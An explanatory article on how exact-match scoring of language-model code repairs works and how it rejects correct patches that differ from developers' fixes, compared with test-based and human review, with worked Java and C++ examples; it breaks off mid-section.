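# Exact-match scoring of generated code patches, and what it misses compared with human judgement of correctness

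## What a generated patch is and what it means for one to be correct

Exact match scores a code repair written by a language model by comparing it with the repair a human developer made to the same code. It counts the model's repair as right only if the two are identical, character for character or token for token (a token is a unit of code such as a name, an operator or a bracket). The comparison takes little effort because nobody has to run the program or read the repair. But programmers can usually repair a fault in more than one way, so exact match can reject a correct repair because it differs from the developer's.

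The method belongs to automated program repair, the field that builds tools to fix software without human help. A *bug* is a fault that makes a program behave differently from how it should, and a bug that an attacker can exploit is a *vulnerability*. A *patch* is a change to the source code. Developers usually store it as a *diff*, a listing that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, reproduce the developer's diff for a bug known as Lang-24, from the Java library Apache Commons Lang:

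```diff
- return foundDigit && !hasExp;
+ return foundDigit && !hasExp && !hasDecPoint;
```

The line is in a routine that checks whether text is a valid Java number. It handles text ending in L, which marks a long integer in Java. `&&` means "and" and `!` means "not", so the old line accepted any such text that had a digit and no exponent. A long integer cannot have a decimal point either, but the old line accepted `1.1L`. The developer added the missing check for a decimal point.

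A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run parts of the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for Lang-24 could pass `1.1L` to the routine and check that it returns false.

### How a benchmark supplies the answer key

To measure a repair tool, researchers need bugs with known fixes. They mostly find them in the history of open-source projects, where version control keeps the code from before and after each fix. *Bugs.jar*, a collection of Java bugs, is a good example of what a full benchmark entry contains. Each entry has the buggy source code, a bug report, a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug and at least one passes, and the developer's patch, which passes every test. The developer's patch is the *reference fix*, which some researchers call the gold patch. The repair tool gets the buggy code, sometimes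 with the bug report, and proposes a *candidate patch*.

Four benchmarks matter most for exact match and its rivals.

- Defects4J holds 854 reproducible bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, each with a test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it.
- HumanEval-Java is the work of Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, who planted 164 bugs by hand in Java versions of short programming exercises, so that the models they studied could not have met the bugs in training.
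- Big-Vul, from Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, links 3,754 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to the changes that fixed them, across 348 GitHub projects.
- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents, is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

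The maintainers of Defects4J manually remove unrelated changes, such as tidying or new features, from each developer's fix, so an exact match on Defects4J is a match with an edited version of the developer's commit. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) introduced the collection with 357 bugs. It has grown since then, so two papers that both report "Defects4J" results may have used different numbers of bugs.

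SWE-bench Verified has two groups of tests for each issue. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after a developer's fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that a patch doesn't break unrelated features. The model sees the issue text and the code but not the tests, and its patch must pass both groups.

Big-Vul contains pairs of functions, before and after the fix, but nothing that can be run to test a patch. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* that this is common in function-level datasets built from public vulnerability records, so researchers fall back on substitutes that are easy to compute. Their example is VulRepair, a vulnerability-repair model whose main reported result, "perfect prediction rate", is the same as exact match. Researchers still use exact match partly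 because such datasets have no test suites.

### Three questions that look like one

A claim that a model "fixed" some number of bugs can mean that its patches match the reference fixes, that they pass the tests, or that they make the software do what it is required to do.

Lang-24 is small enough to show the answers coming apart. ACS, a repair tool that does not use a language model, left the old return line alone and put a check in front of it:

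```diff
+ if (hasDecPoint==true){return false;}
  return foundDigit && !hasExp;
```

The patch's text differs from the reference fix, so exact match rejects it. But the two versions return the same result for all eight true/false combinations of the three flags in the code. Another candidate might return false when the input is exactly `1.1L` and otherwise change nothing. If the test suite contains no other long integer with a decimal point, this candidate passes, even though the routine still accepts `2.5L`.

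| Candidate for Lang-24 | Same as the reference fix? | Passes the tests? | Does what is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the developer's line | yes | yes | yes |
| ACS's early return | no | yes | yes |
| Special case for `1.1L` (invented) | no | yes | no |

The table leaves out patches that solve the reported problem but fail the tests. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, the larger set from which the 500 issues come. A user of the scikit-learn library reported that one of a function's settings had no effect. The accompanying test passes only if the patched code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model isn't shown. A model could deal with the reported problem sensibly and still have almost no chance of passing.

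Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes every test they ran on it. A *correct* patch does what the software is required to do. *Ranking Plausible Patches by Historic Feature Frequencies* (2024) explains that a plausible patch may still be incorrect because a test suite is only a partial specification. It checks a finite number of behaviours, and the program may still go wrong on the others.

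A third term, *semantically equivalent*, describes a candidate that behaves the same as the reference fix on every input that can reach the code. ACS's patch for Lang-24 is an example. Neither equivalence nor correctness guarantees the other, although much of the literature treats the terms as synonyms. When Liu and colleagues reviewed patches that other researchers had labelled correct, one of the implicit rules they found was that a candidate may throw the same exception as the reference fix with a different message. This is strictly a difference in behaviour, but accepting it is reasonable unless another part of the software reads the message. Liu and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the developer's patch may be wrong, in which case an equivalent or identical candidate repeats the mistake.

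A repair model's score depends on how correctness is defined. *RepairLLaMA* (Silva, Fang and Monperrus, 2023) reports results under three definitions for a model built on CodeLlama-7B, which is small by present standards. The model was tested on 488 Defects4J bugs that can each be fixed by changing a single function, with ten candidate patches per bug. For 195 bugs (40%), at least one candidate passed all the tests. For 144 (30%), the researchers judged at least one candidate equivalent to the reference fix, with two of them labelling independently and the third breaking ties. Only 124 bugs (25%) had a candidate that matched the reference exactly, including spaces and formatting.

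Newer, stronger models still produce plausible patches that are incorrect. In *BRIEF* (2026), a repair agent running on GPT-6-Luna, given a repair plan before it wrote any code, produced plausible patches for 336 Defects4J bugs and correct ones for 256. Reviewers therefore rejected about a quarter of the plausible results, a share similar to that for the far weaker model in *RepairLLaMA*. The two studies used different bugs and reviewers, so this similarity is weak evidence.

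*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing code that fails to compile, separately measures whether the patched code compiles, whether its behaviour fits the developer's intent (people judge this by hand) and whether it matches the developer's repair. Other papers conflate these questions. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a study of vulnerability repair, discusses a candidate patch that adds only a check for a null pointer. The patch stops the known attack but is labelled incorrect "because it is not equivalent to the developer-provided patch". It may well be incomplete, but that reason doesn't establish it, since a patch can differ from the developer's and still remove the vulnerability. To show that the patch is wrong, a reviewer would need an input on which it misbehaves, or an argument that one exists.

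### Scoring errors and the standard behind them

A scoring method can reject a correct patch (a *false negative*), as exact match does with ACS's patch for Lang-24, or accept an incorrect one (a *false positive*), as a thin test suite does with the special case for `1.1L`. False negatives are the larger worry with exact match, and they are not rare. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developer's.

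Both definitions take correctness as the standard, but correctness is hard to observe because few projects have a complete written statement of what their software must do. Wu and colleagues describe this as the problem of finding an *oracle*, the source that determines the expected outcome. The oracle can be an existing test, the reference fix or a reviewer's judgement, and any of these can be wrong about what the software should do. Running more tests checks more behaviour but doesn't make any single expected result more trustworthy. The aim is easier to state for security patches, since a good patch removes the vulnerability and leaves the intended behaviour intact. But as Nepal and colleagues note, checking that directly requires tests or working exploits, which these datasets often lack.

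In practice, then, every verdict on a patch comes from a stand-in for correctness, and three are in common use.

String match compares the text or tokens of the candidate with those of the reference fix, and exact match is its strictest form. A match is good evidence that the candidate is correct, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the reference is one of several possible correct fixes.

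Test-based scoring uses a *test harness*, the software that builds the patched program, runs the tests and records the results. A genuine test failure normally means the patch is wrong, but a patch that passes may still be wrong in ways the tests do not cover.

In human review, a person reads the generated patch and judges it against the developer's fix and the intended behaviour. Reviewers can recognise a correct patch that looks nothing like the developer's fix, but they are slow and do not always agree.

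Matching the reference fix is evidence that a patch is correct, and failing a test is evidence that it is incorrect. This leaves a large group of candidates that pass the tests but don't match the reference fix, and that nobody has reviewed. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) describes how evaluators handle these patches by convention: some count them as incorrect, some drop them, and some trust the tests and count them as correct. None of these conventions adds evidence about the patch, and each can produce a different score from the same candidates.

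### What depends on the score

The most familiar use of patch scores is to compare models. Exact match can distort the ranking, because a model that writes in the style of the original developers will lose fewer correct patches to it than an equally able model with a different style. If exact match wrongly rejected the same share of every model's correct patches, the scores would be too low but the ranking would stay the same. Tests can also distort a ranking, and Nafis points to work in which stronger tests, with no other change, reordered the SWE-bench leaderboard.

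Developers also use patch scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts receive numerical rewards, and training shifts the model towards attempts that score higher. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, survey the rewards used for code and find that repair systems mostly rely on compiling and testing the patch where they can. Where tests are missing or resource-intensive, some systems instead reward similarity to a reference patch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a model for code repair this way, without running any code, and tried both a comparison of the text and a language model's judgement of similarity in meaning. The textual reward gave unreliable guidance when similarity fell below 0.5, roughly as one would expect, because both hopeless patches and good ones written differently from the reference can receive low textual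 scores. A scoring error during training does more harm than one in a results table, since the model learns from it.

AI companies also use patch scores to track what their models can do, including for safety purposes. In 2024, OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of its measures of how far models can act autonomously under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. False negatives matter for this purpose because they make a model look less capable than it is. When OpenAI screened out issues with unfair tests or vague descriptions, the score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the Verified set, citing tests that still rejected correct patches and *contamination*,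 the presence of benchmark problems or their fixes in a model's training data.

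## Computing an exact-match score step by step

Two papers can report different exact-match scores for the same model on the same bugs. Before computing the score, a researcher must choose which code to compare, which differences to ignore, how many candidate patches the model may submit for each bug, and what to do with a patch that doesn't fit into the program. A small invented bug shows how each choice affects the score.

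A Java program reads the item at position `i` in an array called `xs`. Java numbers positions from zero, so an array of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2. The program should read the item only if the array's length is greater than `i`, but a buggy line also lets it do so when the two are equal.

```java
if (xs.length >= i)      // buggy line
if (xs.length > i)       // reference fix
```

Suppose that models propose these six candidates:

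```text
A   if (xs.length > i)
B   if ( xs.length>i ) /* stay inside the array */
C   if (xs.length - 1 >= i)
D   if (!(i >= xs.length))
E   if (xs.length - 1 > i)
F   if (xs.length >= i)
```

Four of the six patches, A to D, are correct. A is the reference fix verbatim, and B is the same code with different spacing and a comment. C checks that the length minus one is at least `i`, which is equivalent to the length being greater than `i` because both are whole numbers. D negates the opposite condition to get the same result. E is wrong because it rejects the last item. With three items and `i` equal to 2, it checks whether 2 is greater than 2. F is the unchanged buggy line.

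### Which piece of code to compare

The widest unit compared in these studies is the whole file. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that drafts code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Each patch consists of new code and the line numbers where it belongs. The system applies the patch to the original file, and the patch is an exact match only if the resulting file is identical to the one that engineers finally pushed. Candidate A would pass only if it was inserted at the right line and the model changed nothing else in the file. This method rejects a correct line in the wrong place, but it would also reject a patch that added a stray blank line at the end of the file.

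*An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (Tufano, Watson and colleagues, 2018) compared single functions of up to 100 tokens. The model had to reproduce the whole function, including the code that needed no repair, so a mistake anywhere in it prevented an exact match.

The narrowest unit is the changed code alone. In *SequenceR*, Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues (2019) gave their model a buggy file and the number of the faulty line, and compared only the replacement line with the developer's. On 1,116 bugs in short functions, this model matched 344 reference fixes (30.8%), while the function-level model of Tufano and colleagues matched 157 (14.1%). The unit explains only part of that gap, because the line-level model also received more of the surrounding code and the location of the bug.

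A scorer can also compare diffs directly, but a diff normally includes some unchanged lines around the change so that software can locate it. Silva and colleagues experimented with models that wrote diffs with either one or three lines of this context. The same repair produces different text in the two formats, so comparing raw diffs can reject a candidate just because it includes a different amount of context. Applying both diffs and comparing the resulting code avoids this problem.

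The unit also determines what counts as one bug. When a developer's fix changed several functions, Tufano and colleagues treated each function as an independent bug fix. Cai and Jiang (2025), in *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair*, split fixes from real projects into hunks, which are runs of consecutive changed lines, because their models could read only short inputs. A fix with three hunks becomes three test items, and a model can earn a point for one of them even if the program would stay broken without the other two.

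### Which differences to ignore

*Normalisation* is any processing of both the candidate and the reference before the comparison. Without it, the method is plain string match, which is how Silva and colleagues define exact match. Plain string match accepts only A of the six candidates.

Removing whitespace and comments brings in B. The scorer has to respect the rules of the language while doing it. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so deleting all whitespace can make two different programs look the same, and in any language the spaces inside quoted text are part of the data. It is safer to use a lexer, a program that splits code into tokens. For the reference fix it produces eight:

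```text
if   (   xs   .   length   >   i   )
```

B produces the same eight, so token match accepts A and B.

A parser goes one step further and arranges the tokens into an *abstract syntax tree*, which records how the parts of the code fit together. *AST match* means that the candidate and the reference have the same tree. In outline, the trees for this bug are:

```text
reference, A, B    if:  xs.length > i
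C                  if:  (xs.length minus 1) >= i
D                  if:  not (i >= xs.length)
```

C and D have different trees from the reference, so AST match rejects them even though they behave identically. It accepts A and B, as token match does. The two methods can give different results when punctuation is redundant. For example, an extra pair of brackets around the condition adds two tokens, but many parsers build the same tree with or without them.

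| Candidate | String match | Token match | AST match | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference verbatim | accept | accept | accept | yes |
| B, new spacing and comment | accept only if ignored | accept | accept | yes |
| C, subtracts one | reject | reject | reject | yes |
| D, negated condition | reject | reject | reject | yes |
| E, refuses the last item | reject | reject | reject | no |
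| F, unchanged | reject | reject | reject | no |
| Total | 1 of 6 (no normalisation) | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

AST match adds fewer matches when a model already copies developers' layout closely. For the CodeLlama model that Silva and colleagues used, AST match raised the number of matched Defects4J bugs from 52 to 70 before they trained the model on repairs, and from 124 to 125 afterwards. They applied it only to patches that had passed the tests.

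The names of these measures mean different things in different papers. Cai and Jiang use "syntactically correct patch", or SC, for a tree comparison. Tufano and colleagues use "syntactically correct" to mean only that a parser can read the patch, so candidate E qualifies even though it is wrong. In *ComBench*, SC stands for semantic correctness.

Variable names are the last thing scorers commonly normalize. Suppose a fix needs a new variable for the last valid position, which is named `last` in the developer's patch and `end` in the model's. The two patches do the same thing, but the model's fails under every method in the table. A scorer can relabel the variables in both versions in order of declaration, so that `last` and `end` both become `VAR_1`. C and D would still fail because they declare no variables.

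Renaming is safe only for variables declared inside the code being compared, so it can't be used when comparing single lines. If a scorer numbered every name in order of appearance, `lo < hi` and `hi < lo` would both become `VAR_1 < VAR_2`, and a reversed inequality would count as a match.

Tufano and colleagues renamed far more than local variables because their model could handle only a small vocabulary. They replaced most names and literal values with labels, kept 272 very common ones such as `i` and `0`, and removed comments. To keep the labels consistent, they labelled the buggy function first and reused its labels in the fixed one. In the example, `xs` would become `VAR_1` in both versions and `i` would stay as it is.

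Normalisation can erase the repair itself. If a developer's commit changes only a comment and the scorer strips comments, the code before and after is identical, and a model that returns the buggy code unchanged gets a match. Tufano and colleagues removed such pairs from their data. Anyone setting up a scorer can test for this problem by submitting the buggy code unchanged, as candidate F does, which should score zero.

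### The formula and the number of candidates

Let *N* be the number of bugs, *r<sub>j</sub>* the reference fix for bug *j*, and *c<sub>j,1</sub>* to *c<sub>j,k</sub>* the *k* candidates that the model submits for it. Write *ν* for the chosen normalisation. Then:

$$\mathrm{EM@}k=\frac{\text{number of bugs } j \text{ with } \nu(c_{j,m})=\nu(r_j) \text{ for at least one } m\le k}{N}$$

The score is a share of bugs, whereas the totals in the table are shares of candidates. A model that submitted all six candidates for the example bug would get full credit for that bug, because A is among them.

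The order matters when *k* is smaller than the number of candidates. Suppose the model ranks them F, E, D, C, B, A. It gets no credit at *k* = 1. It first gets credit at *k* = 5 under token match, for B, and at *k* = 6 under string match, for A. D and C are also correct repairs and rank higher, but they get no credit under either method.

The match rate can depend heavily on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per fix. With one attempt, the 2018 model of Tufano and colleagues matched 9.22% of 5,835 fixes to functions of up to 50 tokens. It matched 36.31% with ten attempts and 50.16% with fifty. For functions of 51 to 100 tokens, the rate rose from 3.22% with one attempt to 28.55% with fifty. Tufano and colleagues produced the candidates by *beam search*, which builds several outputs at once, token by token, and keeps the *k* most probable at each step.

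A larger *k* doesn't always raise the score as much. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of tools that automate parts of code review, finds that the highest-scoring model for revising code after a reviewer's comment gained only two percentage points when allowed ten candidates instead of one. It suggests that the model's ten answers may have been too alike, perhaps because of overfitting or leaked test data.

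Some papers, such as *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023), call the same quantity Top-1, Top-5 or Top-10 accuracy. The scorer uses the reference fix to find the match among the *k* candidates, but a developer with a new bug has no reference fix. A score of 50% at *k* = 50 therefore doesn't mean that a developer would receive a correct patch half the time. Tufano and colleagues accept that someone would still have to run tests on the candidates in practice. The score at *k* = 1 is closer to what a user would experience.

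### Patches that do not apply

Some candidates fail before the comparison, for example because the patch gives line numbers that don't fit the file or the model returns no code. Maddila and colleagues count these cases in a separate measure called successful patch generation.

In their figures, GPT-4o, the baseline model when the project began in 2024, produced a patch that the system could apply for 201 of the 206 review comments in the test set (97.57%). The published exact-match rate of 59.22% corresponds to 122 matches out of all 206. Leaving out the five failures would raise the rate to 60.7%. It makes more sense to include them, because a developer who receives an unusable patch still has an unfixed bug. It is also useful to list them separately, since a model that writes good code with bad line numbers needs a different remedy from one that writes bad code.

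The paper defines even this simple measure in two ways. The introduction counts patch generation as successful if the patch compiles, triggers no warnings and passes all tests. The methods section requires only that the model produce a patch the system can apply. A reader who saw only the introduction would therefore think 97.57% was a remarkable result.

*ComBench* let a model try once more if its first answer contained no patch that could be applied. This gives models that often get the format wrong higher scores than they would get without the retry. Chen and colleagues discarded any output that contained the placeholder for an unknown word. That had no effect on exact match, because a real line of code would never contain the placeholder.

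### ComBench's containment rule

*ComBench* defines "exact match" more loosely than the equality test described so far. A candidate matches if the reference diff contains all of the candidate's changes, after the scorer has removed whitespace and comments. The rule applies only to patches that compile.

The leniency is justified because developers often repair a build in the same commit as other work. *ComBench*, which consists of 200 build failures from four large C and C++ projects, cuts each reference fix down to the files involved in the error, but unrelated edits within those files can remain. Under strict equality, a model would have to reproduce those edits as well.

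A candidate can pass the containment test if it omits some of the developer's changes, but not if it adds changes the developer didn't make. Suppose the developer who fixed the array check had also added a line that writes to a log. Candidate A lacks that line, so it would pass the containment test but fail a test that required the whole diff to match. Adding a different log message to A would make it fail the containment test too, because the reference diff doesn't contain that message.

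Taken literally, it also accepts candidate F, because an unchanged program has an empty diff and every diff contains the empty diff. This doesn't affect *ComBench*, where the unchanged code doesn't compile. A benchmark of ordinary bugs, where the faulty program compiles, would have to exclude empty patches explicitly.

The rule can also accept an incomplete repair if it compiles. The results for OpenSSL, one of the four projects, may include an example. Qwen3-32B, working as an agent that could explore the code and run commands, produced five exact matches there, but reviewers judged only four of its patches semantically correct, so they did not consider at least one of the exact matches a proper fix.

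The definitions side by side:

| Study | Code compared | Differences ignored | Candidates per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | one function | layout, comments, most names and values | 1 to 50 |
| Chen and colleagues | one line | spacing between tokens | up to 50 |
| Silva and colleagues | the patch | none for exact match; layout for AST match | 10 |
| Maddila and colleagues | whole file | none | 1 |
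| *ComBench* | the diff | whitespace, comments, missing parts of the reference | 1, with a retry if it does not apply |

### Where the metric came from

Researchers began using exact match in program repair when they started to treat repair as translation. Neural translation systems learned from large collections of sentence pairs, such as French sentences with their English versions. Version control provided similar pairs for code, with millions of functions before and after a fix. In 2018, Tufano and colleagues trained a translation network on such pairs, with buggy code as the source language and fixed code as the target. They selected commits by keywords in the messages, such as "fix" together with "bug". In a manual check of 384 of these commits, 97.6% were bug fixes.

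Tufano and colleagues counted a success when a candidate patch was identical to the developer's version, and called it a "perfect prediction". They didn't check whether their model's patches compiled, because that would have meant downloading and building thousands of projects. VulRepair later used the term in its "perfect prediction rate".

There were alternatives to exact match at the time. Hata, Shihab and Neubig (2018), in *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches Using Neural Machine Translation*, built a similar system and measured how much its output overlapped with the actual fixes. They also asked 20 people whether the output would help them correct the bug, and they often said it would, even when the output wasn't fully correct.

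A year later, Chen and colleagues used exact match on 4,711 one-line fixes and reported 950 perfect predictions (20%). For Defects4J, which has tests, they ran the tests and then checked by hand whether the patches that passed were equivalent to the developers'.

The main alternative to exact match was BLEU, a similarity score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which adapted BLEU to code, notes that earlier studies of bug fixing had used either BLEU or exact match. BLEU is a weak measure of bug fixes because most fixes are small, so the buggy code already shares nearly all its text with the fixed code.

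*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for models of code, showed this weakness clearly. It reused the data from Tufano and colleagues and included a "naive" method that returns the buggy function unchanged, as candidate F does. On the longer functions, this method had a BLEU score of 90.91 and an exact-match rate of 0%, while the best trained model had a BLEU score of 91.07 and an exact-match rate of 5.2%. *CodeXGLUE* made exact match its overall measure for code repair, and the choice spread to related tasks. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) tested models on revising code after a reviewer's comment. Copying the input also scored zero on exact match there, while the best model reached 30.32%.

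All six candidates for the array bug compile, although two are wrong and four differ in substance from the reference. These results contradict one reason *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* gives for preferring exact match, that "only the correct fix can ensure the successful compilation of the code". The better argument is that exact match gives no credit for leaving the buggy code unchanged.

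### Why researchers still use it

*Previously on... Automating Code Review* recommends exact match as the main measure for code revision, reported for one candidate and for ten, because a tiny difference in code can change its behaviour completely while barely changing a similarity score. It also considers exact match easier to compute than BLEU and harder to misread. These are good reasons to prefer exact match to similarity scores, but not to prefer it to running the code where that is possible.

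Running tests on generated patches is often impractical. In 2025, Cai and Jiang used exact match as their primary measure for six datasets in four programming languages. Most of those datasets, including Big-Vul, have no tests. Building old versions of many projects, each with its own compiler and libraries, can also take far more work than the repair experiment itself. With exact match, a laptop can compare thousands of patches in seconds, and the same files always produce the same result.

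Exact match is also used where tests are available. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues used it to compare models before release, although the company's systems could build and test each patch. They call it "extremely restrictive" and treat it as a lower bound on accuracy, which holds as long as the engineers' own patches were right. Once the tool was in use, they measured how often engineers accepted its suggestions. Alongside its other two measures, *ComBench* reports exact match for 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a sign of how closely a model reproduces what developers do.

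Others can repeat a score only if researchers publish how they computed it, and many don't. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* counted 48 combinations of task and metric in the work it surveyed, and 22 of them appeared in only one paper. The details needed to reproduce a metric were often missing.

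## Correct patches that exact match rejects

Token match rejected two of the four correct candidates for the array bug because their conditions were written differently from the developer's. Correct patches for real bugs can differ much more from the reference fix, and normalisation helps less as the difference grows. The table lists these differences from shallow to deep.

| Difference | Example | What rescues the patch | Risk of the rescue |
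|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | extra spaces, a comment, redundant brackets | token match or AST match | small, if the scorer respects the language's rules |
| Names | `last` instead of `end` | relabelling local variables | merging names that mean different things |
| Expression | `b < a` instead of `a > b` | a rewrite rule for that pattern | the rule may not hold for every operand |
| Control flow | an early return instead of a longer condition | a logic simplifier, in easy cases | the simplifier may need facts from outside the patch |
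| Place | the same check one line earlier | ignoring the position of the change | accepting the right line in the wrong place |
| Repair strategy | recalculating a value instead of resetting it | no normalisation | |

Several of the real cases below come from *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019), which compared 177 correct patches for Defects4J bugs with the developers' fixes. The patches came from ten repair tools of the time, none of which was a language model.

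### From spacing to strategy

Comparing tokens or ASTs instead of raw text prevents nearly all mismatches caused by layout. It takes only a few more lines of code, and without it a scorer rejects correct patches that differ from the reference only in layout.

Differences in names take more care to handle. Nafis re-examined the patches that Silva and colleagues had released, relabelling parameters and local variables and removing annotations (labels such as `@Override` that Java programmers attach to code). This turned up 40 groups of patches that contained a disguised copy of the developer's fix but that the released data recorded as failures. But relabelling doesn't resolve every difference in names. CapGen, one of the tools in the 2019 study, wrote out the full package path of a constant that code in the same class can call `NaN`. To treat the two forms as equal, a scorer has to look up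 what each name refers to, as a compiler does.

Similar names from outside the patch may not be interchangeable. In a *ComBench* case from the Bitcoin project, GPT-5 added `#include <span>` where the developer had added `#include <span.h>`. The first header belongs to the C++ standard library and the second to Bitcoin's own code. GPT-5's patch compiled, but reviewers judged it wrong because it broke the project's conventions and could fail in other builds.

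AST match fails when equivalent expressions have different syntax trees. In *SeCuRepair*, a study of vulnerability repair, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that rewriting `a > b` as `b < a` is enough to lose an exact match. In a less obvious example from *ComBench*, the code contained `x ? y`, an unfinished version of the C++ expression that means "if x then y, otherwise something else". One repair changed it to `x && y`, and another completed it as `x ? y : false`. The two repairs give the same result if x and y are both true/false values.

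A scorer can convert known patterns to a standard form before comparing patches, but each conversion must preserve the code's behaviour. If `a` and `b` are calls that each read the next number from a file, swapping them changes which number each call returns. Regrouping a sum of floating-point numbers can change the rounding. The rules will always miss some equivalent pairs, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

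Differences in control flow can sometimes be simplified away. ACS's early return for Lang-24 and the developer's longer condition reduce to the same logical formula, so a simplifier could match them. Closure-115, a bug in Google's JavaScript compiler, is harder. The developer deleted an `if` block. The tool SimFix kept the block and changed its condition:

```java
if (cArg == null && NodeUtil.canBeSideEffected(cArg)) {
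    return CanInlineResult.NO;
}
```

`cArg` is never null when the program reaches this point, so the block never runs and SimFix's version behaves as if the block were gone. A scorer can work this out only from the surrounding code. The program behaves correctly, though a maintainer might well refuse to merge a block that can never run. Such differences usually involve conditions. Of the 33 patches in the 2019 study that made a different change at the developer's location, 21 added, removed or altered a condition.

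For Math-53, a bug in adding complex numbers, CapGen made the developer's change in a different place. Both patches return NaN ("not a number") if either number is NaN. In outline:

```java
public Complex add(Complex rhs) {
    // CapGen: if (isNaN || rhs.isNaN) return NaN;
    checkNotNull(rhs);
    // developer: the same check, here
```

A scorer that compared the added code and ignored its position would accept CapGen's patch, once it had resolved the constant's longer name, but it would also accept the same check in the wrong method. The order of the lines matters when `rhs` is null, although Wang and colleagues say it makes no difference because the line in between only checks for a null argument. With a null `rhs`, the developer's version always throws the exception meant for null arguments, while CapGen's version returns NaN if the first number is NaN and otherwise fails with a different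 exception. CapGen's patch is correct only if the behaviour for a null argument doesn't matter, which is a judgement about the software's requirements.

Correct patches differ most from the developer's when they use a different repair strategy. In the bug Chart-3, a copy of part of a time series kept the old minimum and maximum. The developer reset both values in the method that makes the copy. SimFix changed the method that adds an item to a series, 430 lines away, so that it recalculates both values each time. Wang and colleagues judged the results equivalent. SimFix's patch needs more computation because it goes through the whole series for every item added, but it produces the right values. The two patches have no changed line in common, so normalising them would not make them match.

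Even a perfect test of equivalence would reject some correct patches. Wu and colleagues note that a correct patch can return a different but permissible output or handle unspecified inputs differently.

### CVE-2021-29513

The small patch for CVE-2021-29513, a security vulnerability in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, shows how these differences add up. The faulty function translates a data type from NumPy, a Python library for arrays, into TensorFlow's equivalent. It passes the pointer `descr->fields` to another function without checking whether it is null, which can crash the program.

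Yang and colleagues trained a model, also called SeCuRepair, that added the missing check. They print its patch next to the developer's:

```cpp
// SeCuRepair
if (!descr->fields) {
  return errors::Internal("Invalid numpy type descriptor");
}

// developer
if (descr->fields == nullptr) {
  return errors::Internal("Unexpected numpy data type");
}
```

For an ordinary C++ pointer, `!p` and `p == nullptr` mean the same thing, so both versions return an error in the same cases.

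String match rejects the model's patch, and so does token match, because the model's condition has four tokens and the developer's has five. The syntax trees differ because one contains a negation and the other a comparison. Relabelling variables changes nothing, since both patches already use the same names. A rewrite rule for null checks would make the conditions identical, but the patch would still not match because of the error message.

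To accept a correct patch whose quoted text differs from the reference, the scorer would have to ignore quoted text. That is a bad idea for a whole benchmark, because quoted text can hold a file path, a web address or a database query, and in a security dataset it may hold the flaw itself. A scorer that ignored it could accept a patch that left a dangerous query unchanged.

The two patches differ in their error message, which could change the behaviour of a program that reads it. Strictly, then, they are not semantically identical, although Yang and colleagues call them that. Most reviewers would probably still accept the patch, but that depends on the rule they follow. Nafis and a second annotator rechecked 30 patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, this time requiring each patch to behave the same as the developer's fix on every input. They rejected 13, several only because of an exception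 message or the order of a decimal calculation.

### How many correct patches it loses

Of the 177 correct patches in the 2019 study, 132 made the same change as the developer in the same place. Of the other 45 (25% of the total), 33 made a different change in the same place, 2 made the same change elsewhere, and 10 made a different change elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite this result as evidence against using textual matching to decide correctness.

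Exact match would probably reject more than 25% of correct patches. Wang and colleagues compared the patches by hand, checking whether each made the same kind of edit with the same pieces of code, so some of the 132 they judged to match would fail a text comparison. The sample also left out many correct patches with unusual behaviour, because the tools' developers had normally labelled a patch correct only if it was equivalent to the reference fix. The labels were imperfect, however. Wang and colleagues had 27 third-year undergraduates recheck most of them, with three students per patch, but Math-53 remained in the set.

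The share of correct patches that exact match rejects also varied a lot between tools. Only 1 of ACS's 17 correct patches differed from the developer's, compared with 11 of JAID's 25 and all 4 of Nopol's. Exact match was more likely to reject correct patches for larger repairs. The developer's patch averaged 5.7 lines where the tool made a different change in a different place, compared with 2.3 lines where the two patches were the same.

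Language models show a similar spread. Silva and colleagues tested several on three Java benchmarks (Defects4J, HumanEval-Java and GitBug-Java), with ten candidate patches per bug. They took 90 bugs from GitBug-Java that developers fixed in 2023. RepairLLaMA is their version of CodeLlama-7B, trained further on developers' fixes. The GPT-4 tested is the June 2023 version, so all of these results are dated. The last column gives the share of correctly repaired bugs, as judged by the reviewers, that had no exact-match candidate.

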